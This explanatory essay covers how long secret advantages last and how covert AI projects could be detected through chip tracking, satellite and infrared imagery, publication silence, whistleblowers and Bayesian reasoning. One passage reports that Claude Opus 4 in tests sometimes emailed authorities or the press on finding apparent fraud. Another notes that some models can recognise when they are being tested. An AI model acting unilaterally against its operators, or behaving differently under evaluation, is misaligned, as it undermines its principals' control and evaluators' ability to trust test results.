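In the Mediterranean, the British often learned from decrypts when ships would leave Italy with supplies for the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, they usually sent an aircraft to fly over it. The ships' crews saw the aircraft and assumed it had found them.

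The precautions worked. German investigators looked into suspicious losses several times and concluded that Enigma was secure, and the British public learned about the codebreaking only in 1974. But in February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines as a general security measure, and the Allies could not read those messages for most of the year. An advantage can therefore disappear without anyone discovering the secret if the target changes something for another reason.

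In September 1944, George Marshall, the head of the US Army, described in a letter to the presidential candidate Thomas Dewey how American codebreakers had lost a source through a clumsy operation. American agents had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal, and Japan responded by changing the code its military attachés used around the world. More than a year later, the codebreakers had still not broken the new code.

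In the model, the rate of exposure through use is the number of uses per month multiplied by the chance that each use reveals the secret. If an owner uses a secret ten times a month and each use carries a 1 per cent risk, exposure takes ten months on average. At two uses a month, it takes fifty months, but the owner gains much less each month. An owner who expects rivals to catch up soon has little reason to be so careful. A sudden burst of unexplained successes could therefore come from an owner whose secret is about to lose its value.

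### How long software flaws stay secret

Software flaws offer better statistics than famous historical cases. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined about 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known when the exploits' owners acquired them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more.

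That spread is close to what the simple model predicts. If exploits end at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, a quarter should end within about two years and a quarter should last longer than about nine and a half years. A constant rate was a reasonable approximation for this kind of secret, at least before AI could search for flaws.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that in a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7 per cent of the software flaws in a collection. It also quotes an executive at a company that sells exploits, who thought an exploit's average life was closer to one year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of more than 4,300 flaws and found that others independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent within a year.

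Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a more basic limitation. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public. A government keeping a flaw secret also wants to know how often its adversaries find the same flaw and keep quiet, but nobody can count those cases from public records.

AI has made the RAND figures a poor guide to flaws that widely available models can find. In April 2026 a maintainer of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, wrote on a security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it (Greg KH, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). The Linux kernel's documented policy is now to treat any flaw found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day.

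Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret." Linux's security list used to receive two or three bug reports a week and by March was getting five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

One researcher in the same discussion, oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), said, however, that he had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Linux attracts an unusual number of researchers, so flaws in less popular software may stay secret longer.

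The duplicates also come from people with similar tools. In April 2026 the security company Semgrep asked three leading public models and two open ones to find two flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. None succeeded without very revealing hints, according to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Semgrep sells tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in the outcome of such comparisons. But the result fits the earlier argument about similar AI, that a flaw any good model can find may stay secret for only days, while one that only a hidden model can find may stay secret until other models catch up.

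Once developers publish a fix for a security flaw, the flaw does not stay secret for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, reverse-engineered fixes to the Firefox browser and built working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### How quickly open models catch up

An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The best open models show when an ability has become available to almost everyone.

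Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was an average of four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average gap rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance. The average difference in scores was 8 points, equivalent to between six and seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

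The real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also points out that companies do not always release their best models, so the comparison leaves out any lead from unreleased models.

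The time open models take to catch up with the frontier varies by field and by advance. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's October estimate was six to seven months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, which introduced the approach.

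Suppose a company's hidden model is two months ahead of the public frontier, and open models are four to six months behind that frontier. In six to eight months, anyone could download a model with the same general ability. Competitors with closed models would probably match it sooner.

The company's lead could last longer than eight months, because by then it may have built a better model and still be two months ahead. A general lead lasts as long as its owner keeps improving at least as fast as everyone else. It can shrink gradually, or vanish when a competitor makes a sudden advance.

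A single discovery is different because it stays the same while everyone else improves. Even after an equally good open model is released, someone still has to ask it the right question and, for a material or a medicine, do the laboratory work. A flaw in Linux may stay secret for only days after the release because so many people are looking for flaws in Linux. A recipe for an unusual alloy could stay secret for years if nobody else thinks to look for it, though a person could also find it without AI before any other model catches up.

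The model can allow for this delay. Suppose rivals have no chance of making the discovery for the first six months, until they get a good enough AI. After that, three independent rivals would each take 12 months on average. Leaks occur on average once every 24 months, including during the first six months.

1. The chance that the secret survives the first six months without a leak is *e*^(−6/24), or 78 per cent.
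2. Allowing for secrets that leak early, the average time it lasts within those six months is 24 × (1 − 0.78), or 5.3 months.
3. A secret that survives then lasts another 3.4 months on average, which adds 0.78 × 3.4, or 2.7 months.

The total is 8 months, more than twice the original estimate for three rivals. If the rivals' new AI is very similar to the owner's, they may each need only a few weeks once they have it, and the total falls back towards 5.3 months.

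The owner may keep some of the benefits after the secrecy ends. A trading firm keeps the profits it made, and an intelligence agency keeps the messages it read. If the agency used a flaw to install backdoors in a rival's network, it could keep its access long after the rival fixes the flaw.

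## Searching for hidden chips, power supplies and data centres

An assessor who expects a secret advantage to last for years has time to look for the project behind it. A frontier model needs a lot of hardware, which its owner has to buy, power, cool and house. Most owners need chip makers, electricity companies and builders, all of which keep records.

A physical search works best for finding undeclared facilities, which are data centres or laboratories that their owners should have reported to an overseer but did not. It does little to detect a company's secret work in a well-known data centre. For example, if an AI company moved a tenth of its chips from serving customers to trading shares, it would make no unusual purchases, and its buildings would look the same from above.

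### What a large AI project needs

Chips are the most distinctive input. Specialists often measure computing power in units of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Manufacturers and dealers record who bought the chips, so a search would naturally start with their sales records.

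A large data centre also needs a grid connection or its own power station. Grid operators usually know about big new customers because they have to supply them with a lot of power day and night. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the owner removes with cooling towers or chillers. Satellites can photograph that equipment, and infrared cameras can sometimes detect the heat.

Suppliers of specialised equipment also keep records. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so they need a dense network. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design in which 8,192 chips need 292 network switches. A company that sells switches or transformers may remember a very large order from a customer with no obvious use for them.

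Unlike the chips, power supplies and data centres generally have many uses besides AI. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2024, so an unexplained data centre is probably used for something else.

### How much power and time would a hidden training run take?

Suppose a hidden project has 100,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In theory an H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips stand idle for part of a training run while data moves between them. A more realistic figure is 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 40 per cent of the maximum. The training time is then:

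5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart estimate a total of about 130 MW including the rest of the servers, and Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW with the network. At 130 MW, the project would use as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes. The project could use half the chips and half the power, but the run would take 290 days, and competitors would have twice as long to catch up.

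130 MW is modest by the standards of the leading companies. Colossus, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, has a published capacity of 300 MW, and the largest AI sites are now reaching a gigawatt, nearly eight times what the hidden project would need. But 130 MW would stand out among data centres of all kinds. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 in the world had a capacity above 10 MW.

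Newer chips reduce the power needed, because the work AI chips do per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Better training methods further reduce the power needed to reach a given ability, by the factor of about three a year that Stix and colleagues cited. The table shows the power needed to finish in 145 days if both trends continue and the project can get the newest chips.

| Years of progress | Same number of operations | Same ability in the finished model |
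|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 1.2 MW |

On these figures, a project that would need a conspicuous site today could fit into an ordinary office building in three years, but its model would then be three years out of date. A project meant to stay ahead of public systems cannot shrink like this, because its competitors are using the same improvements and adding more hardware every year.

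Organisations also keep using old chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation. Assessors should therefore look for old chips as well as new ones.

### What satellite images can establish

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much an analyst can learn about data centres from ordinary satellite photographs, using two large sites whose locations were already public.

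On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at a 100 MW data centre it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and in August the steel was still nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

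The other was Colossus, where analysts at Epoch AI counted the cooling units and estimated that the site could use between 200 and 500 MW, a range that includes the published 300 MW. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had permission for only 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after complaints from the public. Outsiders did find equipment that the company was not supposed to have, but they already knew where the site was.

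The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are useful for tracking construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding an unknown one. Data centres vary in appearance between companies and countries, and smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, so searching a whole country is expensive.

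An image also cannot show which chips, if any, are inside a building. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the estimate for Colossus is consistent with about 150,000 to 380,000 chips. The site had about 200,000.

An analyst might notice a long, flat-roofed building going up beside an army base, with a new substation next to it. From images taken over several months, the analyst could work out when construction began, how big the building is and roughly how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, but not whether the army is building an AI system. The army might want the building for weather forecasting or storing intelligence records, and the substation might serve the base.

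The same images could more easily show that the suspicion was wrong. If the finished building had loading bays on every side and no sign of cooling equipment, it would probably be a warehouse, although some data centres have cooling systems that are hard to recognise from above. To infer much about AI from the building, the analyst would need another kind of evidence, such as a delivery of AI chips to the base.

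Infrared images may help find hidden data centres, because a data centre that runs constantly stays at a steady temperature while nearby buildings cool at night. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to study data centres but has not yet tested the method.

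### How feasible are the different methods?

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement on AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have reason to hope that checking is possible. These are some of their ratings for methods that involve physical traces.

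| Method | What it would show | Feasibility | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of AI chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite photographs | New data centres, chip factories and power equipment | High | Under 1 year |
| Infrared satellite images | Buildings that stay at a steady temperature | High | Under 1 year |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of chips and other components | High | Under 1 year |
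| Chips that answer timed signals | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and parts | Secret chip production | Medium | 1–3 years |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to using the method, not that it would reliably find a hidden project. For example, they rate satellite photographs "high" but say these are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. The ratings assume that governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

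The timed signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, though not to a particular building. Each chip must prove its identity with a secret key, and it is unclear whether existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

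### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no AI chips, but very few factories that can make the chips. An overseer who knows where every chip went does not need to recognise a data centre from above. A government may also be more willing to account for its AI chips than to let foreigners visit every building that houses its classified computers.

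The two approaches can support each other. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 AI chips, or if the suspect is a company rather than a state. A company has fewer ways to disguise a site and more employees who would object.

Millions of AI chips are already in use, which makes tracking them harder than if it had started with the first one. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where the chips are, and public databases leave out most of them. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its database covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by computing power. It covered about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China.

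Smuggling also makes sales records less reliable. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, which is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and enough for six of the 100,000-chip projects in the worked example. Court cases and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

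The trade was still active in September 2026, when C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described routes through universities and through other countries in South-East Asia.

A smuggled chip isn't necessarily part of a secret AI project. Many of the Chinese companies that want these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work. But the figures show that hundreds of thousands of chips can end up with owners who do not appear in the manufacturer's records. Finding no suspicious sales to an organisation is therefore not strong evidence that it has no chips.

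### Data centres under the sea

If large data centres on land attract attention, a state might consider putting one on the seabed, where cold water would cool it for free. Teague and colleagues examined whether anyone could train a frontier model this way, using 100,000 H100-equivalents as their test case.

Existing underwater data centres are far smaller. In 2018 Microsoft sank a steel capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it for two years. It drew 240 kilowatts, so a 150 MW site would be more than 600 times as large. Cooling would be manageable even at that scale, and so would power, because submarine cables already carry a gigawatt or more.

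Maintenance is the main obstacle to training a large model on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run with 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix a fault by unplugging a part and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the owner would need many spare parts installed in advance and would still lose time.

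A working site could be hard to detect. Its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface, so thermal satellites would probably miss it except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of its electrical transformers, which sounds much like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and satellites can look for those that stop broadcasting. The capsules would have to come from one of the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. Repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the site.

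Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could hide a data centre underwater if it cared more about secrecy than cost, but that hiding one on land would be much easier. Intelligence agencies already watch shipyards and cable ships for other reasons, so looking for underwater data centres as well might cost them little, but it would be a mistake to spend much of a limited search budget on this.

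### What a physical search can miss

The worked example assumes that all 100,000 chips are in one place. Developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, and Google has already done so with its Gemini models. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, which is too little to stand out among the world's data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could eventually afford to spread a large training run over many such sites. This is one of their main reasons for tracking chips, since a state that used more sites would still have to buy as many chips.

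Some research needs very little hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports a 2025 finding by his colleague Peter Barnett on the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers had come up with about half of these methods using less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could do that many operations in less than four days, and they use about as much electricity as ten American homes. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

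This does not mean that someone with eight chips could secretly build a frontier model. Barnett counted only the compute used to develop each method, and training the models then took far more. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ones at scale. Scher cites other work showing that some of the most important methods help much more in large models than in small ones. A small secret team could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which would work in a large model.

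A hidden project might also avoid training. A government that gets a finished model from a company, or steals one, needs only enough chips to run it. For a small job, such as looking for flaws in one piece of software, a few servers might be enough. If a search finds no site big enough for training, that is good evidence that an organisation has not trained its own frontier model, but weaker evidence that it isn't using one.

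### How far could a hidden project get?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to trace their AI chips and move them to data centres that both can monitor. It presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan would fail if either country could overtake the other with a secret project, so the proposal estimates how fast such a project could move.

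In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises the estimate that the two governments would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would find most of them easily in enormous data centres and trace others through customer records. If China hid 1.5 per cent of its chips and used them to build a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

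The 98.5 per cent figure looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of China's computing power was smuggled in. Customer records alone would miss far more than 1.5 per cent. The governments would have to find most of the smuggled chips in another way, such as by inspecting the large data centres where many of them probably are.

The estimate of ten years or more depends on how much a lack of compute would slow the project. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, which is about 200 times what the hidden project has. The hidden project would still be large by today's standards, and could finish the 145-day training run from the worked example in 29 days.

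Critics find the delay hard to believe. The agreed pause begins in 2030, and without it superintelligence would arrive in about 2031. One critic asked why a secret project should need more than ten years to do the one remaining year of work. Plan A also requires companies to be open about their research, so the secret project could read about new methods instead of discovering them itself.

The plan's defenders reply that compute is a key driver of progress. Under Plan A, the public projects would improve their models mainly by using more compute and would avoid developing new methods where possible, leaving less for a secret project to copy. The defenders also think someone would very probably find a project of that size before it succeeded.

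A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*. With one two-hundredth of the compute, a year's work then takes 200^*a* years:

- If *a* = 1, research slows down as much as compute shrinks, and the work takes 200 years.
- If *a* = 0.43, it takes about 10 years.
- If *a* = 0.2, it takes just under 3 years.

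Nobody outside the AI companies knows the right value because, as Scher notes, there is no public answer to how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. The factor of 200 may also be too large, because it compares the hidden project's compute with the whole world's. The world's research compute would be divided among many companies, some of them doing the same experiments, so the gap between the hidden project and any one company would be smaller. The AI Futures Project says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

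The estimate also assumes an agreement that doesn't exist. No one has traced 98.5 per cent of today's chips, and owners don't have to say what they use them for. A government that wanted a secret AI project now could build a large data centre openly and say it was for something else.

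## Searching through people, publications and unexplained results

A government that disguises its data centre well still has to recruit and pay specialists and keep their work out of journals. Other people may notice, and some of the specialists may talk.

### A secret project noticed in a library

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, was serving as an air force lieutenant near the front at Voronezh. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes undergo fission, or split, on their own, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. The university library still had the American journals, but they contained no response and no other new papers on fission. According to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the leading nuclear physicists' names no longer appeared in the journals at all, even on papers about other subjects.

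Flyorov correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* mentions other letters to scientists and officials. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones.

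The inference was strong because Flyorov knew that physicists had published steadily on fission since its discovery in 1938. The silence could still have had an innocent cause, since the war had also moved many physicists to radar. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance of such a silence if the Americans were building a bomb, and a 10 per cent chance if they were not. The silence was then eight times as probable with a secret project as without one. This figure, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly evidence supports a suspicion.

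Flyorov's letter may have achieved little. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence had also known more than Flyorov for months. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that in October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. Flyorov's observation could have eased that doubt, because someone planting false documents in London could not easily have kept fission papers out of American journals as well.

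### When silence is normal

AI companies already publish little about their best methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some AI papers for six months. Suppose a company with a hidden project has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet about its methods, and a company without one has a 90 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so this kind of silence is almost worthless as evidence of a hidden project.

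Flyorov's method could still work in fields where a company's scientists do publish. If an AI company's chemists have published a paper a month for three years and then stop, an assessor should ask why. The assessor can also check whether their university co-authors, who have their own reasons to publish, stopped at the same time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already collects scientific papers systematically to look for undeclared work, and Scher thinks inspectors could adapt this practice to AI.

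Ordinary secrecy will produce false alarms. Biologists may withhold a result because it is dangerous, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government issue secrecy orders to stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Thousands of these orders are in force, and most have nothing to do with AI.

An assessor who looks in more places will also find more false alarms. Suppose an agency follows 1,000 research groups, and in any year 1 per cent stop publishing because a grant ends or a professor retires. Ten groups will look suspicious each year even if nobody is hiding anything. A group's silence is stronger evidence if the agency already suspected its employer.

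### Experts who move and money that has no obvious purpose

In *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalls leaving Princeton for the secret laboratory at Los Alamos. The organisers had told the Princeton physicists to buy their train tickets elsewhere, because a rush of people buying tickets to New Mexico at Princeton's small station would attract attention. Feynman assumed that everyone else would obey, so he bought his ticket in Princeton. The clerk had been handling crates bound for New Mexico for weeks, and concluded that they were all for Feynman.

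A recruiter, landlord or bank might notice signs of covert AI work, such as an AI company with no medical business hiring toxicologists, or a ministry paying for a laboratory that appears in no published plan. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for unusual hiring and rentals of AI chips.

Tracking careers is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands, with a range from thousands if only technical staff at the leading companies count to tens of millions if every software engineer does. These people change jobs often, and many join young companies that have not yet announced a product, so one person's disappearance from public view is weak evidence of a covert project. It would be harder to explain why six specialists in the same narrow field left different employers within a few months without saying where they were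 going.

### Successes that no known method explains

Igor Kurchatov, the scientist in charge of the Soviet bomb project, was known among his colleagues for his brilliant intuition. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that many of Kurchatov's insights came from stolen documents, which he was not allowed to show his colleagues. Some of them correctly suspected that he had hidden help, but wrongly thought it came from another Soviet group working on the same problem.

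The same mistake is possible with AI. A company that keeps solving problems its staff should find very hard might have a hidden model, a stolen file or an unusually good employee, or it might be lucky. If 10,000 investment funds each have an even chance of beating the market each year, about ten will do so ten years in a row and look as if they had a secret method.

Scher proposes a related check for a world in which governments have agreed to stop improving AI. Independent evaluators would test AI models regularly, and an unexplained gain in ability would suggest that someone had broken the rules. Today an assessor could ask whether a company's products have improved faster than its known staff and hardware can explain. But outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. Researchers also cannot yet predict well how much a given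 amount of work will improve a model. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate.

### Scher's list of methods

Testing models in this way is one of 28 methods that Scher catalogued in June 2026. He asked how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research, but left open what the ban should cover. Eight methods are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at known chips and three at preventing dangerous knowledge or systems from spreading. The table lists the eight for covert projects in his order of priority.

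| Method | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Give insiders secure channels, rewards and perhaps asylum | Payments by the US financial regulator |
| Intelligence on known targets | Watch the communications, payments and hiring of likely offenders | Traditional intelligence work |
| Intelligence on unknown targets | Work out who might run a project, then look for them | Searches for secret weapons programmes |
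| Interviews | Question researchers and officials | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Warrants and inspections | Search buildings, files and computers | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Orders from leaders | Tell staff that secret research is a serious offence, even under orders | A CIA director's order of 1973 |
| Lie detection | Screen researchers and officials | Polygraph tests at the CIA and NSA |
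| Sting operations | Pose as a secret project to catch willing researchers or chip owners | Drug, terrorism and weapons cases |

Scher ranked the methods by weighing their likely benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy, technical difficulty and the research still needed. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Governments already know how to use both, and a whistleblower channel intrudes very little on people who have nothing to report.

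He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would pay no fine, so someone else would have to fund the reward. Informants also need legal protection, and those in hostile states may need asylum for their families.

AI staff may have an unusual reason to talk. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work, and that some care more about whether AI will endanger humanity than about which country wins. He also warns that intelligence officers may miss valuable information because they don't recognise the technical terms, and recommends basic AI training for all of them.

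An interview can reveal a contradiction even if nobody confesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff, and Scher suggests letting a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent abuse. A search can reveal more, because research is difficult and people write down their ideas and experiments. The same convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has yet used this right. Countries may be reluctant to accuse each other formally, and an AI agreement with the same right could have the same problem.

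In 1973, James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages and became known as the "Family Jewels". Asking insiders directly can work, at least when the head of the organization wants to know.

Scher calls his ranking informal and remains unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban. He admits that AI research is harder to find than past secret weapons programmes because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. Governments could also abuse some of the methods to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. An earlier assessment by Scher and Thiergart judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective, but it adds less support than an independent one would.

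Several of the methods would also need an agreement that does not exist. For now, an assessor without police powers can offer a safe way to report, interview people who are willing to talk, and read what they have published.

### What happens when AI replaces the witnesses

All the methods that depend on insiders become weaker as AI takes over research. Scher points out that secret AI research now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI can do the experts' work. An AI system has no career to follow, and its owner can copy it without hiring anyone.

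The effect on leaks can be large. Using the earlier assumption that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given month, these are the chances of at least one leak in a year:

- With 400 staff, 38 per cent.
- With 40 staff, 5 per cent.
- With 4 staff, about 0.5 per cent.

The last four people might also be the most loyal, because the owner would choose whom to keep. Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets. But he argues that an extra human source could still become more valuable, because AI will make other kinds of intelligence cheap to collect and fill them with convincing fakes. Someone inside could, for example, say which intercepted phone calls were real.

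AI systems can also leave evidence, such as logs of their instructions and experiments. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors have to find the computers first, and until then the owner controls the logs. Some AI systems might report wrongdoing themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that in tests, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to email the authorities or the press when it discovered apparent fraud. Inspectors would be unwise to rely on this, because the owner of a hidden system can retrain it or cut off its access to email.

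In mid-2026, people were still important to frontier research, so interviews and whistleblower channels are probably more useful now than they will be in a few years.

### Combining two signs

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a company has a hidden AI project in materials science. It then learns that several of the company's metallurgists have vanished from conferences, which it judges five times more probable if the project exists. It also learns of unexplained spending on furnaces, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the calculation has three steps:

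1. Turn the starting probability into odds. A 2 per cent chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. Multiply by both likelihood ratios. 1 × 5 × 3 = 15, so the odds are now 15 to 49.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability. 15 ÷ (15 + 49) = 0.234, or about 23 per cent.

The chance that it is guilty has risen more than tenfold, to 23 per cent, but the company is still more likely to be innocent than not. This could justify asking for its records, but not accusing it publicly.

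Suppose both reports came from the same former employee. If he invented one, he probably invented the other, so the second adds little evidence. Counting only the first gives odds of 5 to 49, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

Two signs can be related even when they come from different people. The company might have started an ordinary aircraft parts business and kept it quiet to surprise its competitors, in which case it would need both the metallurgists and the furnaces. The regulator should ask whether one sign would make the other more likely if the company had no hidden AI project. Here it would, so multiplying 5 by 3 gives too high an answer.

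The starting probability matters just as much. With the same two independent signs, a regulator who started at 1 per cent would reach 13 per cent, and one who started at 5 per cent would reach 44 per cent. Two careful people can disagree for this reason alone, so both should state their starting probability.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, shows how a fairly good test can mislead when its target is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and a lie detector catches eight of them. At a plausible level of accuracy, about 1,600 innocent employees would fail too. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee, but only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy.

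### The Iraqi weapons that did not exist

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited four human sources. The United States and its allies invaded the following month. Investigators who then searched Iraq found neither the laboratories nor stockpiles of biological weapons.

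A presidential commission on the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in its *Report to the President* (2005) that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany and made up his story. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Americans, who circulated almost a hundred reports. The CIA could not question him itself until 2004. Another of Powell's four sources was a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator in May 2002.

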